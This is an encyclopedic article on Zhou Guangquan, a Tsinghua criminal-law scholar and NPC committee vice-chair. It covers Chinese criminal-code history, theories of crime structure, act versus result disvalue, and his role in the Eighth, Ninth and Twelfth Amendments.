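# Zhou Guangquan: criminal-law scholar at Tsinghua and member of China's national legislature

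## Training and early career at Tsinghua

Zhou Guangquan (周光权) is a Chinese scholar of criminal law and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. His faculty page, Tsinghua University Law School's *ZHOU Guangquan* (2020), gives his term as dean of the law school as July 2022 to June 2025. In March 2023 he was a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. According to Tsinghua University Law School's *院长专栏* (Dean's Column), he had by then taken part in national lawmaking for 15 consecutive years. He has both taught students how to read the criminal code and helped to examine the bills that change it.

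### The Criminal Law

The People's Republic adopted its first criminal code in 1979, thirty years after its founding. Sun Wen (孫文, 2018), in *現代中国の犯罪体系の行方* (The Future of the System of Crime in Contemporary China), describes it as a transitional text, drafted with little legislative experience and due for a wide revision later. It contained only 129 offences. Where it had a gap, a court could punish by analogy, applying the article closest to the act, with the approval of the Supreme People's Court. Between 1981 and 1997 the legislature also passed 24 separate criminal statutes and inserted penal provisions in 107 places in non-criminal laws. Just before the 1997 revision there were 262 offences, about half of them outside the code.

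One problem with this patchwork was that statutes differed on how much of a group's crime each member must answer for, a question that arises whenever several people commit a crime together. The smuggling statute of 21 January 1988 made the ringleader of a group answer for the value of everything the group had smuggled. The embezzlement and bribery statute of the same date applied this rule to ringleaders too, but in serious cases extended it to other principal offenders.

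A full revision entered the official legislative plan in July 1988 and took almost nine years. Analogy caused the sharpest dispute. Supporters argued that no code can foresee every harmful act, and that analogy spares the legislature from constantly amending the text. Opponents argued that it contradicts the principle of legality, under which nobody may be punished for an act that was not already a crime under the law. Many political leaders and the legislature's drafting staff wanted to keep analogy for the time being. A draft of November 1988 would even have loosened the limits on it by letting lower courts follow an analogy that the Supreme People's Court had approved in an earlier case. Scholars and practitioners objected, and the drafters withdrew the change a month later.

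The draft of August 1995 was the first to drop analogy and include the principle of legality. The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which heads the prosecution service, supported the change. The many statutes passed since 1979 already covered the serious cases, and courts had seldom used analogy. The Ministry of Public Security warned against abolishing analogy hastily unless the new code left no gaps.

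The NPC passed the revised Criminal Law on 14 March 1997, and it took effect on 1 October. Article 3 contains the familiar rule that forbids conviction where the law does not expressly make an act a crime, but it also requires courts to convict and punish according to law where it does. Sun calls this requirement a "positive" principle of legality and cites the criminal-law scholar He Bingsong, who explains that it is meant to stop officials from acquitting at will or treating a grave crime as a light one. The article therefore restrains leniency as well as protecting the accused against the state, which is a wider purpose than the principle of legality usually has.

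The 1997 code has 452 articles and 412 offences. Of these offences, 116 came from the 1979 code, 132 came from the separate statutes and scattered provisions, and 164 were new. The general part (总则) has 101 articles and contains the rules that apply to every crime, such as those on intent, negligence, mental disorder, joint offending and punishment. The specific part (分则) has 350 articles, which define the individual crimes and set their penalties. In a theft case, a court needs the article on theft for the description of the crime, and the general part for what acting intentionally means and whether a mental disorder allows a reduced sentence. Chinese teaching divides the subject the same way, into 总论 (the general part) and 各论 (the specific part), and Zhou has written a textbook on each.

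After 1997 the legislature passed one more separate statute, a December 1998 decision on foreign-exchange fraud, and then switched to numbered amendments, passing ten between December 1999 and November 2017. An amendment alters the text of the code itself without changing the order of its articles. For example, the rule on lenient treatment of offenders aged 75 or over became an extra article directly after Article 17. The first seven amendments changed only the specific part. The eighth, in February 2011, was the first to change the general part, and it also abolished the death penalty for 13 offences.

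Much of the argument about which acts belong in the criminal code depends on the idea of a legal interest (法益), the good that a criminal prohibition protects, such as life in the case of homicide or public safety in the case of arson. Chinese scholars share the term with their German and Japanese colleagues. The idea helps judges decide how far an offence reaches. For example, an owner who secretly takes back a bicycle from the person who stole it has stolen nothing if the law of theft protects ownership, but the answer is less clear if it protects possession as such. Legislators can use the idea to test new offences, since a ban that protects no identifiable good has no place in a criminal code. Zhou uses it this way in his article *法典化时代的刑法典修订* (The Revision of the Criminal Code in the Age of Codification), where he accepts new minor offences on condition that the protection of legal interests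 stays restrained.

The code itself still uses the wording of 1979. Under Article 14, a person acts intentionally if he knows that his act will have a result harmful to society and wants or accepts that result. A proposal during the revision would have required instead that the offender know of a result, or an act, that the law makes criminal, but the drafters' working rule was to leave unchanged anything that raised no problem of principle. "Harmful to society" is a looser standard than harm to a legal interest, because it does not require anyone to identify the interest at stake.

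### How a bill passes

The full NPC meets once a year. Its Standing Committee, which the NPC elects from among its deputies, usually meets every two months and passes most laws, including the amendments to the Criminal Law. Two other bodies do most of the work on the text of these laws. The Constitution and Law Committee is one of ten special committees, and all its members are NPC deputies, according to a chart by NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. The Legislative Affairs Commission is a working body under the Standing Committee, and its staff are civil servants, apart from a few of its leaders. A professor who wants a seat on the Constitution and Law Committee must therefore become a deputy first.

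The Commission usually gets involved at the start of lawmaking. It drafts the most fundamental laws and their later updates, and it has had an office for criminal law since 1983. It cannot submit bills itself, according to Fan's *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (2018, last updated July 2025). The Council of Chairpersons, made up of the Standing Committee's chairperson, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general, submits them.

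Standing Committee members then discuss the bill in groups, and Commission staff record and summarise what they say. Since April 2008 the Standing Committee has published the first draft of almost every bill for public comment, and since 2013 its publication rule has also covered later drafts, except the final one. The Commission condenses the comments into an internal brief for legislators, who do not receive the comments themselves.

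The next step is called "unified deliberations" (统一审议). The Constitution and Law Committee, known until 2018 as the Law Committee, considers the views received, then sends the legislature a revised bill with a report on the main changes. No other body or individual can formally put amendments to a pending bill before the legislature for discussion or a vote, so an ordinary Standing Committee member who dislikes a clause has to persuade this committee. Since 2023, its reports must also explain any constitutional issues that a bill raises.

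This gives the committee great formal power, but in practice it shares that power with the Commission because it has no staff of its own. Fan counts nineteen committee members in July 2025, eleven of them full-time, whereas the Commission employs more than 200 people. The Commission's staff sort the opinions and recommend amendments to the committee, and some scholars have found that these staff can filter out views that the leadership does not share. The Commission's director is usually also a vice-chair of the committee, the rank that Zhou held in 2023.

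The most obvious thing a criminal-law professor brings to the committee is that he knows the subject of a bill as well as the staff do, and can judge their recommendations for himself. But the committee issues the revised bill and the report in its own name, so crediting a particular clause to Zhou requires other evidence, such as his own account or a record of the debate.

### From Renmin to a new law faculty

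Zhou earned his doctorate in law at Renmin University of China, also in Beijing. The English version of his faculty page lists the degree as a J.D., which in the United States is the first professional degree for lawyers. "Doctor of law" (法学博士), the term used in the Chinese-language author's note to his *Support from Substantial Law in the Reform of Sentencing Procedure* (2010), is the better description.

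The law faculty that Zhou joined at Tsinghua had been re-established only in the 1990s. Tsinghua University dates its first law school to 1929. In 1952 a national reorganisation of higher education turned Tsinghua into a polytechnic for training engineers, and the law school merged into Peking University and other institutions. According to Tsinghua University Law School's *History*, the university restored a department of law on 8 September 1995, under Wang Shuwen, and turned it into a law school in April 1999, with Wang Baoshu as its first dean. This explains why some of Tsinghua's own pages date the revival to 1995 and others to 1999.

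The law department started very small. Wang Zhenmin, a constitutional lawyer who was dean from 2008 to 2016, described its beginnings at an anniversary meeting in April 2010, which Tsinghua University Law School's newsletter, *通讯* (2010), reported. The department opened with "two and a half" teachers. Wang counted as the half because he had not yet finished his doctorate, which he too took at Renmin. There was one administrator, an office of a little over 20 square metres and a library of fewer than 200 books. The nine students who enrolled in the first year graduated a year late, in 1999, because the department did not at first have the right to award master's degrees. Ma Junju, a professor who arrived in those years at the age of 56, remembered that two chairs and a long sofa were enough for a staff meeting.

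Funding came from Hong Kong, where three leading lawyers set up a charitable trust for the department in April 1996. The businessman Rong Zhijian gave the trust HK$30 million, and in December 1999 the law school had its own building. The school grew mainly by hiring scholars from elsewhere, and by 2010 it had 55 teachers and nearly 1,500 students. Wang told the same meeting that in 2009 the school had published 17 articles in China's three most prominent legal journals, more than any other law school. In a wider group of fifteen journals, it came fourth with 76 articles. The China University of Political Science and Law, which had more than 600 staff, came first with 87. Wang presented these figures as dean at a celebration, but credited the article count to the China Law Society, the national association of jurists.

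Criminal law was one of the school's strengths. In its account of the years after the revival, Tsinghua University Law School names three well-known teachers, and two of them, Zhang Mingkai and Zhou, are criminal lawyers. A third criminal lawyer, Li Hong, was teaching foreign criminal law to Tsinghua's doctoral students in 2010. Sun later chose Zhang, Li, Zhou and Chen Xingliang of Peking University to represent the Chinese debate on the structure of crime, and gives each of the three Tsinghua professors a different position. Zhou so developed his views among close colleagues who disagreed with him on the basic question of their field, in a faculty too new to have an established doctrine.

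Zhou was a full professor by the spring of 2010. On 31 March he and Song Yushui, a judge and NPC deputy, took part in a student forum on equal compensation for loss of life and equal weight for every vote. According to the author's note of April 2010, he was also deputy chief procurator of the First Branch of the Beijing People's Procuratorate.

The article that carries the note is about reformers' efforts to improve the procedure by which courts decide on a sentence. Zhou argued that a better procedure would fail unless criminal law itself first made clear what a sentence rests on and which circumstances count towards it. Once that is settled, prosecution and defence have definite points to dispute at the sentencing stage, and the judge has more material for reaching an accurate sentence.

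## Textbooks and theory of crime

Zhou's two textbooks are *刑法总论*, on the general part, and *刑法各论*, on the specific part. Sun works from the second edition of *刑法总论* (2011). After a chapter on theories of crime, Zhou sets out the objective requirements of a crime: who acted, the act or omission, its result, and the causal link between them. The next chapter covers the subjective requirements, chiefly intent and negligence, and the one after that covers grounds that exclude a crime, such as self-defence or insanity. Unfinished crimes, accomplices and overlapping offences come last.

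Chinese scholars have disagreed since the 1980s about what a court must establish before it convicts, and whether it must do so in a fixed order. Zhou arranges his textbook chapters according to his own answer, which lies between the two main theories.

### The four-element theory

The theory that Zhou set out to reform came from the Soviet Union. A Soviet textbook appeared in Chinese in 1950, but criminal-law scholarship stalled from the anti-rightist campaign of 1957 until the end of the Cultural Revolution. Gao Mingxuan and Ma Kechang revived the Soviet scheme in their 1982 textbook *刑法学*, and that scheme remained the prevailing doctrine for decades.

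Zhu Hejian (朱賀堅, 2021), who defends the scheme in *中國大陸犯罪構成理論之研究* (A Study on the Theory of Crime Constitution in Mainland China), explains it with the offence of murder. The court must find four things:

- the object, which means the social relation that the law protects and the crime infringes, here the victim's right to life
- the objective aspect, here an act that unlawfully takes a life
- the subject, a person old enough and sane enough to bear criminal responsibility
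- the subjective aspect, here the intent to kill.

If one element is missing, there is no crime. Judges may take the elements in any order and return to one they have already examined. Zhu sees this as a strength, and gives the example of an official who takes public money. The court looks at what he did, then asks whether he meant to keep the money, which would make it embezzlement. If he meant only to use it temporarily, the court goes back to the facts. Misappropriating public funds has different conditions for illegal activities, business and other uses, so the court must find out what the money was used for and then check his intent again.

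The main difficulty is self-defence. A sane adult woman who intentionally kills an attacker seems to meet all four elements. Supporters of the theory answer that her act did no harm to society. But that makes social harm a further test outside the four elements, and it is unclear how it relates to them. Sun reports this objection from Chinese scholars who prefer German and Japanese theory. They also complain that the four elements do not separate whether an act was wrong from whether the person deserves blame.

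### The tiered theory

The German and Japanese theory makes this separation and fixes the order of the steps. A court first asks whether the conduct matches the definition of an offence. If it does, the court asks whether the conduct was unlawful or was justified, for example by self-defence. If it was unlawful, the court then considers culpability, meaning whether it can blame this person given his age, his mental state and what he could have known. The conduct of the woman who kills her attacker matches the definition of an offence, but the court acquits her at the second step because she acted in self-defence.

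Zhang Mingkai, the best-known Chinese supporter of this approach, illustrates the difference between unlawfulness and culpability with a 13-year-old boy who kills someone. When Zhang wrote, nobody under 14 could be criminally liable. (An amendment has since lowered the limit to 12 for certain grave cases of killing and injury, if the Supreme People's Procuratorate approves prosecution.) Zhang argues that the killing is still unlawful, since the law protects the victim however young the killer is. Other people may therefore use force to stop the boy. Similarly, a court can order the return of goods that a mentally ill person stole, although it cannot punish the thief.

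The distinction also affects people who help the offender afterwards. Li Hong (黎宏, 2008), in *结果无价值论之展开* (Developing the Theory of Result Disvalue), criticises the view that parents who destroyed evidence for their 13-year-old son, after he had killed a neighbour's child, were not guilty of harbouring a criminal. On that view, the boy was too young to be a criminal, so his parents had not harboured one. That argument fails if "criminal" can also mean a person who has committed an unlawful act matching an offence, as Zhang proposes for several provisions of the code.

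In Sun's judgement, the tiered theory had caught up with the four-element theory among Chinese scholars by 2018. According to Sun's earlier research, lawyers in the Republic of China already used three tiers before 1949, and the four elements go back through Soviet and Russian writers to the German jurist Berner. Both theories therefore came from Germany, and the tiered one reached China first, although supporters of the four-element theory often call theirs the traditional one.

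### Zhou's reform

Scholars in the reform camp accept that the four-element theory has defects, but fear that replacing it entirely would confuse courts that have long used it. Zhou keeps the familiar words "objective" and "subjective", and has the court establish the objective requirements first, then the subjective ones, and finally check whether anything excludes the crime. The last step brings self-defence and other justifications into the system, and also covers excuses such as insanity. Zhou also takes mental capacity out of the "subject" element, where the four-element theory places it, and treats the lack of it as an exception.

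Zhou describes this as reasoning from rule to exception. Someone who intentionally causes a death has normally committed a crime, and the court needs to look further only if something seems unusual. Sun compares the result to English and American law, where the prosecution proves a guilty act and a guilty mind and the accused may then raise a defence.

Zhou's model was the Japanese scholar Hirano Ryuichi, who wanted criminal theory to concentrate more on solving problems than on perfecting a system. But Zhou disagrees with Hirano about intent, which Hirano treated purely as a matter of culpability. Zhou counts it towards both unlawfulness and culpability, because he thinks unlawfulness consists of both harm to a legal interest and the will to break a norm.

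Sun sets this system beside those of Zhang, Li and Chen Xingliang. Chen has proposed two systems, in different textbooks.

| Scholar | Order of examination | Where intent belongs | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Mingkai | Offence definition and justifications, then culpability | Culpability | Adopt the tiered theory |
| Li Hong | Objective requirements, including justifications, then subjective requirements | Subjective requirements | Keep the four elements in modified form |
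| Chen Xingliang (2008) | Objective side, culpability, then the amount or gravity where the offence requires it | Culpability | Build a Chinese system |
| Chen Xingliang (2010) | Offence definition, unlawfulness, culpability | Offence definition and culpability | Adopt the tiered theory |
| Zhou Guangquan | Objective requirements, subjective requirements, exclusions | Unlawfulness and culpability | Reform the four elements |

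Some of the differences are smaller than the labels suggest. Li defends the four elements by name, but by 2012 had rearranged them so thoroughly that Sun finds the result very close to the Japanese tiers.

The law on accomplices is a good test of such systems because they must explain how far one person's guilt depends on another's. Suppose an official has his wife, who holds no public office, obtain a bribe for him. Only an official can commit the offence of accepting bribes as a sole offender. On Zhang's reasoning, the husband commits it directly, since he controls the attack on the integrity of his office, and the wife assists him. Zhou calls the husband an indirect perpetrator, someone who commits a crime through another person, but like Zhang treats the wife as an accessory. Li agrees with Zhou about the husband but thinks the wife can be a joint perpetrator if her part was large enough.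 All three would convict the husband, so in practice the disagreement matters mostly for the wife. Sun thinks Zhou overlooks Zhang's simpler solution, which is that the husband demands the bribe and the wife only carries the message.

Sun's more serious criticism of Zhou concerns mistaken self-defence, as when a man hits a stranger because he wrongly believes the stranger is about to attack him. Under Zhou's order, the court finds at the second step that the man hit the stranger intentionally. At the third step it finds that there was no attack, so self-defence does not apply. Many lawyers would say that the man lacks the intent of an ordinary assailant, but by then the court has already found intent.

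Sun considers two solutions and criticizes both. The court could deny intent at the second step because the man believed he was defending himself. But a person who really is under attack believes the same thing, so the court would also have to deny intent in cases of real self-defence, making the third step largely unnecessary. Alternatively, the court could find that he had the intent needed for unlawfulness but not the intent needed for culpability. Hirano himself had criticized this solution when another Japanese scholar, Dando Shigemitsu, proposed it, because it concedes that intent is essentially a matter of culpability. Sun attributes the problem to Zhou's wish to use one scheme both as an account of what crime is and as a procedure for judges.

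This is a weakness in a system meant to give judges a clear order, but it does not show that Zhou would convict the man of an intentional crime. Sun finds it unclear how Zhou would handle such cases.

### Result disvalue and act disvalue

Zhou counts intent towards unlawfulness, which puts him on the "act disvalue" side of a wider dispute. "Disvalue" (无价值) means whatever the law treats as bad about conduct. Supporters of result disvalue hold that conduct is unlawful because it harms or endangers a legal interest, and that what the offender was thinking matters only for culpability. Supporters of act disvalue also count the manner of the act and the offender's intent towards unlawfulness. Li compares the result approach to watching a documentary backwards, from the harm to the person who caused it, and the act approach to watching it from the beginning.

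Hardly anyone now holds that the result is irrelevant. Most supporters of act disvalue hold a two-part theory in which harm to a legal interest and the wrongness of the act both count. Zhou's definition of unlawfulness has these two parts, and his books show that he has long supported act disvalue. Li lists Zhou's 2002 book *法治视野中的刑法客观主义* (Objectivism in Criminal Law from the Perspective of the Rule of Law) among the works that propose using act disvalue to rebuild the Chinese idea of social harm. Zhou published *行为无价值论的中国展开* (The Development of Act-Disvalue Theory in China) in 2015 and the third edition of *刑法学的向度* (Dimensions of Criminal-Law Scholarship), whose subtitle also includes the term "act disvalue", in 2023.

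Li argues for result disvalue mainly from the text of Chinese law. The Japanese code punishes theft without mentioning an amount, so stealing a single sheet of paper is technically a crime. Chinese offences often require a "relatively large" amount or "serious" circumstances, and Article 13 of the Criminal Law excludes acts whose circumstances are clearly minor and whose harm is not great. Below these thresholds, the same conduct may be only an administrative offence, which the police can punish with a fine or a short detention. Even where the code names no threshold, the authorities may add one. Article 245 forbids illegal searches, but under the Supreme People's Procuratorate's 2006 rules, prosecutors open a case against an official only in listed circumstances, for example if he searched at least three people or homes, or beat or humiliated the person he searched. Li concludes that in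 China the result usually decides whether an act is a crime.

This argument is strong against anyone who would ignore results but weaker against Zhou, because the two-part theory also requires harm. A threshold shows that a certain amount of harm is necessary for a crime, but not that harm is the only thing that makes an act unlawful.

Li also worries that judges who consider intent too early will judge the person instead of the deed. Suppose someone fires toward a man walking a large dog, and the bullet passes between them. On the traditional Chinese view, the shooter is guilty of attempted murder if he was aiming at the man, but if he was aiming at the dog, he only attempted to damage property, which is not punished. Li objects that the man was in the same danger either way, and would convict the shooter of attempted murder in both cases. Li is right about the danger, but it does not justify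 both convictions. Li's own theory still requires intent at the culpability stage, so a shooter who wanted to hit the dog would be guilty of attempted murder only if he also accepted that the man might die.

Li also objects that act disvalue brings social ethics into the criminal law. Zhou responds by defining the norms an offender violates as legal rules of conduct, such as the ban on killing, and not ethical ones. Bai Langtao (柏浪涛, 2025), in *论刑法中的“行为规范”* (On "Norms of Conduct" in Criminal Law), cites Zhou's 2015 book for this view and counts it among the pioneering studies on this side. Bai also cites Zhou's 2023 book for the idea that an unlawful act damages the effectiveness of such a rule, which criminal law exists to uphold. On this view, a thief does wrong both by depriving the owner of property and by defying a rule that everyone relies on.

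Zhang objects that saying unlawful conduct breaks a legal norm only repeats that it is unlawful and does not explain why. The objection would be decisive if Zhou relied on norms alone, but he also requires harm to a legal interest, which supplies a reason for the norm.

One case favours Zhou, although Zhu uses it to defend the four elements. A driver within the speed limit kills a pedestrian who is crossing illegally. Normally the driver has done nothing wrong. But if he saw the pedestrian early, could safely have avoided him and drove on regardless, he has committed murder. The two drives may look identical to an observer, but they differ in what the driver knew. A supporter of result disvalue can consider this knowledge under culpability, but can then hardly avoid saying that the innocent driver also acted unlawfully and merely deserves no blame.

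### A killing that saves a life

The two accounts differ most clearly in an example that criminal lawyers call accidental defence (偶然防卫). A shoots and kills B out of hatred, without knowing that B was about to shoot C, and so saves C's life.

A supporter of result disvalue looks at the outcome, in which an unlawful attacker died and his intended victim lived. Li explains self-defence as a weighing of interests, in which the law protects an attacker's life less than an innocent person's. The law therefore accepts this result, and A's hatred cannot make it unlawful. Li warns in general terms against convicting people who do good with bad intentions, since this would punish them for their attitude. Zhang also treats the shooting itself as justified defence. He reasons that a conviction needs both an objective and a subjective side, so the absence of the objective side is enough to acquit.

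Under the two-part theory, the court must also consider the act as A performed it. A did not know of any attack, meant to kill, and broke the ban on killing. He rescued C by luck. Anyone who accepts Zhou's definition of unlawfulness has to count this intent against A. The rescue may cancel the wrongful result, but the wrongful act remains. The case then resembles an attempt, in which a person tries to commit a crime but the unlawful result does not occur. This reasoning leads at least to liability for attempted murder, and it rules out a full justification for someone who did not know he was defending anyone.

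Bai takes a narrower position. He accepts that A's shot stopped an unlawful attack and that A may therefore have committed no crime, but he rejects Zhang's description of the shot as self-defence. He argues that self-defence is a right, which people may exercise each time they are attacked, and that nobody has a right to kill an enemy in the hope that the enemy turns out to be a murderer. He therefore requires that people acting in self-defence know they are defending themselves or someone else.

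Such cases are rare outside the classroom. Li notes that when Japanese scholars from the two camps compared their conclusions in the 1990s, they found little difference on realistic cases. In practice, the camps disagree more about how early the state should punish. According to Li, supporters of act disvalue are more willing to use criminal law to strengthen people's respect for rules, and therefore more willing to punish attempts, preparation and threats to abstract interests such as public order.

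In 2025 Bai still described the dispute as fierce, and shifted it to what the law can sensibly tell people to do. Zhang holds that intentional and negligent killing break the same norm, which is to avoid causing death. Bai objects that such a command gives no guidance. In one of his examples, a woman buys breakfast for her husband, who dies because a shop assistant has poisoned it. Under Zhang's norm, she has met all the objective requirements of a homicide offence and escapes liability only because she could not have foreseen the death. Bai thinks the law had nothing to forbid her from doing. He proposes that people unaware of the danger have a duty to take specified care, while those aware of it have a duty to prevent the harm. Intentional offenders would also break a ban on seeking the harm.

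Bai's argument supports Zhou's side but differs from Zhou's version of it. Bai rejects a distinction he finds in Zhou's 2015 book between norms for judges, which evaluate conduct, and norms for citizens, which guide it. He thinks both kinds of norm evaluate and guide conduct. He also thinks that defining unlawfulness as the breach of a norm is too weak, because it establishes only that an act conflicts with a rule. In his view, the definition should include the judgement that the act ought to be prohibited.

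## Work in the national legislature

While developing this theory, Zhou also sat on the Law Committee, which examined China's bills and became the Constitution and Law Committee in 2018. The newspaper *Southern Weekend* quoted him as a member in August 2010. The remark appears in *Chinese Government Considers Reducing Number of Crimes Punishable by Death* (2011), an analysis by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body that monitors human rights in the country.

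### Posts and terms

Zhou's legislative work probably began in 2008. According to the law school's Dean's Column, by March 2023 he had taken part in national lawmaking for 15 consecutive years, the length of three NPC terms (the eleventh to the thirteenth). This figure does not refer to a particular office, so it does not show when he rose from committee member to vice-chair.

A deputy can sit on a special committee without belonging to the Standing Committee. Article 65 of the constitution bars Standing Committee members from holding office in the prosecution service. In April 2010 Zhou was deputy chief procurator of a branch of the Beijing procuratorate, so he cannot have been on the Standing Committee then. This matters for his part in the Eighth Amendment, because only Standing Committee members vote on amendments to the Criminal Law.

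In March 2023 the NPC elected Zhou to its fourteenth Standing Committee, as one of 159 members below the leadership. His current term as vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee very probably began at the same session, on 5 March. Nanhai Today's *十四届全国人大设10个专门委员会* (2023) reports that the NPC approved that committee's chair, vice-chairs and members at the session's first plenary meeting because the committee had to examine a bill on the Legislation Law before the session ended. Zhou was still vice-chair in April 2025.

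He probably still holds both posts in December 2026. Under the *Organic Law of the National People's Congress* (China Daily, 2021), a Standing Committee stays in office until the next NPC elects a new one, which should happen in March 2028. Several members resigned or lost their seats between 2023 and October 2025, but Zhou was not among them. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee appointed twelve new vice-chairs to six special committees, according to the list published by Xinhua, the state news agency. None of them went to the Constitution and Law Committee, which is consistent with Zhou still being in office, but a list of appointments would not show a departure.

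### The Eighth Amendment and the death penalty

The Standing Committee began discussing the Eighth Amendment on 23 August 2010. The draft would abolish the death penalty for 13 of the 68 offences that carried it. CECC notes that this would be the first reduction since the People's Republic adopted a criminal code in 1979.

None of the 13 offences involved killing:

- smuggling cultural relics, precious metals, rare wildlife or ordinary goods
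- fraud with bills, financial vouchers or letters of credit
- issuing false tax invoices, and forging such invoices or selling forged ones
- theft
- teaching others how to commit crimes
- robbing ancient cultural sites or tombs, and stealing fossils.

The death penalty for theft was rarely used because the 1997 code had already limited it to serious thefts from financial institutions and serious thefts of precious cultural relics.

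Zhou told *Southern Weekend* that courts had rarely or never imposed the death penalty for these offences under the 1997 code. He still thought that eliminating it was valuable for the future of criminal legislation, because this made clear the "fundamental value orientation" of the Criminal Law. The newspaper presented him as one of the people working on the bill, and he spoke as one, referring in the English translation to the crimes "for which we're eliminating the death penalty".

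Nobody outside the system could check Zhou's claim about past use of the death penalty for the 13 offences, because China treats the number of death sentences and executions as a state secret. Dui Hua, a human-rights organisation based in San Francisco, estimated that China executed as many as 5,000 people in 2009, and Xinhua reported that courts mainly used the penalty for crimes such as murder, rape and robbery. If Zhou was right, removing the 13 offences from the list could have saved very few lives. A change in 2007 had a much wider reach because it gave the Supreme People's Court back the power to review every death sentence.

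Cong Bin, a member of the Standing Committee, raised the main objection to the bill. He argued that economic crime was rising and that it might be the wrong time to give up the death penalty for it. On Zhou's account, however, courts almost never imposed the penalty, so it could hardly deter much and the legislature was giving up little. Li Shishi, the director of the Legislative Affairs Commission, similarly said that the change would not harm social stability or public security. Many members of the public worried instead that corrupt officials would escape execution. Chen Sixi, another Standing Committee member, replied that the proposal had never covered corruption or bribery.

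The Standing Committee held a second reading in December and passed the amendment on 25 February 2011. It took effect on 1 May, according to China Daily's *Revisions of China's Criminal Law*. The amendment abolished the death penalty for all 13 offences, leaving 55 capital crimes. It also exempted people aged 75 or over at the time of trial, unless they had killed by especially cruel means. The bill also contained harsher punishments for organised crime.

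Zhou had argued that the symbolic change would matter later. The Ninth Amendment, in 2015, removed the death penalty from nine more offences, leaving 46. These included fraudulent fundraising, for which the young entrepreneur Wu Ying had come close to execution before the Supreme People's Court overturned her death sentence in May 2012, and forcing people into prostitution, which, as Dui Hua points out, involves a degree of violence. Courts had hardly used the penalties abolished four years earlier, but they did use some of those abolished in 2015. This supports Zhou's argument, although both amendments followed the same government policy of gradual reduction and the first need not have caused the second. The reductions then stopped, and neither the Eleventh Amendment nor the Twelfth abolished the death penalty for any further offence.

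### The Ninth Amendment and Article 290

Zhou criticised part of the draft Ninth Amendment. The Standing Committee first considered the bill in October 2014 and published a revised draft for public comment in July 2015. One aim of the bill was to fill a gap left when China abolished re-education through labour in late 2013. That system had let the authorities detain people for up to three years without a criminal conviction. Without it, the police could respond to many minor disturbances only with administrative detention of 10 or 15 days.

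Article 290 punished people who gathered a crowd to disrupt public order. The drafters wanted to extend it to what they called persistent and disruptive petitioning. Petitioners take grievances to government offices, often because a local authority has taken their land or a court has rejected their case, and some return many times. According to Dui Hua, the July draft added two provisions. The first covered anyone who repeatedly disrupted the work of state organs and did not stop after an administrative penalty. The second covered anyone who repeatedly organised or paid for illegal gatherings. Both carried up to three years in prison.

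After the additions, the offence no longer required a crowd. A petitioner could commit the first crime alone, and a person who gave money for a gathering could commit the second without attending it.

Zhou objected that criminalizing such acts would make it harder to supervise local party and government bodies and to check that they govern according to law. For example, a farmer might return to the county office every week to complain about the loss of his land. The local police decide whether he has disrupted the office's work, and they also impose the administrative penalty. If he returns after being penalized, he has met a central condition of the new crime. The authorities he is complaining about would therefore have a large say in whether his persistence becomes criminal.

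A criminal charge arguably protected the farmer better than re-education through labour, under which he could have lost his liberty for just as long without a trial. A prosecutor has to bring a case, and a court has to find that he committed a defined offence. This protection was weaker than it appears, because prosecutors had already made Article 290 a common charge against activists. In 2013 the Supreme People's Procuratorate had even linked illegal assembly and crowd offences to the aim of "subverting state power". Better procedure would also not have answered Zhou's objection, because he doubted that such conduct should be a crime at all.

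Zhou supports act disvalue, but in this case he opposed extending criminal law to protect public order. He weighed the order of government offices against the public's interest in supervising them. His position qualifies Li Hong's view that supporters of act disvalue are more willing to use criminal law to protect public order.

The Standing Committee passed the Ninth Amendment on 29 August 2015, after three readings, and it came into force on 1 November. The enacted text kept both additions, but placed them in paragraphs of their own:

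| Conduct | Further conditions in the enacted text | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly disrupting the work of state organs | The person does not stop after an administrative penalty, and the conduct has serious consequences | Up to three years in prison, short-term detention or supervision in the community |
| Repeatedly organising or funding illegal gatherings | The gatherings disrupt public order, and the circumstances are serious | The same |

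The legislature kept the older crowd offence in the first paragraph and added medical work to the activities the paragraph protects, so the article now clearly covers crowds that stop a hospital from operating.

Returning after a fine is therefore not enough to make the farmer guilty. A court must also find that he caused serious consequences. This condition narrows the offence, but nothing shows that Zhou's criticism led to it. Dui Hua does not mention the condition in its short summary of the July draft, but it may have left out a phrase that was already there. The legislature rejected Zhou's main point, since one person acting alone can still commit the crime.

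Dui Hua quotes Zhou on this issue as a Tsinghua professor. His remark is therefore a scholar's public criticism of a bill, unlike his 2010 comment, and cannot be taken as the Law Committee's view. If he was a committee member in 2015, as the 15-year count suggests, the committee submitted in its own name a text that one of its members had publicly criticised.

### The Eleventh and Twelfth Amendments

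The Standing Committee passed the Eleventh Amendment, which lowered the age of criminal responsibility for some grave cases, on 26 December 2020. The Twelfth followed on 29 December 2023 and took effect on 1 March 2024. It changes seven articles, which Changhao Wei, the editor of NPC Observer, divides in his newsletter *December 2023* into those on bribery and those on private-company corruption.

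Before the amendment, the code allowed longer sentences for the least serious cases of giving a bribe than for equivalent cases of taking one. The amendment gave both offences the same three ranges of imprisonment. It also listed seven circumstances that call for a heavier sentence within the range, such as bribing several people or bribing judges and police officers. The legislature made these changes because prosecutors charge people who give bribes much less often than the law allows.

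The other changes extended to private companies three offences that had previously applied only to state-owned ones. A manager of a private company can now be prosecuted for running a competing business, steering profits to family or friends, or selling off the company's assets cheaply for personal gain.

Zhou had a stronger formal position for the Twelfth Amendment than for the Eighth. He was now a vice-chair of the committee that examined the bill and could vote on it as a member of the Standing Committee. These roles do not show what he thought of the bill, because a vice-chair may disagree with clauses that his committee recommends. The result does not show how he voted either, because the Standing Committee votes anonymously by electronic button.

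### How far his influence can be traced

Zhou's remarks on the Eighth and Ninth Amendments show what he thought of two proposals, but his effect on the texts is much harder to establish. He supported ending the death penalty for the 13 offences, and the law that passed did so. But *Southern Weekend* published his remark on 26 August 2010, three days after the Standing Committee began debating the proposal, so the remark cannot have been its origin. He may have argued for the change earlier and in private. However, the Legislative Affairs Commission drafts such bills, and its director, Li Shishi, explained the first draft of the Ninth Amendment to the legislature in October 2014.

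Some important decisions are made before the public sees a draft. According to reports cited by Dui Hua, internal drafts of the Ninth Amendment would have limited the death penalty to the "most serious crimes", the standard in an international covenant that China has signed but not ratified. The drafters dropped the phrase after unnamed opponents within party or state institutions objected. A scholar on the Law Committee could have argued for or against such a clause without leaving a public record.

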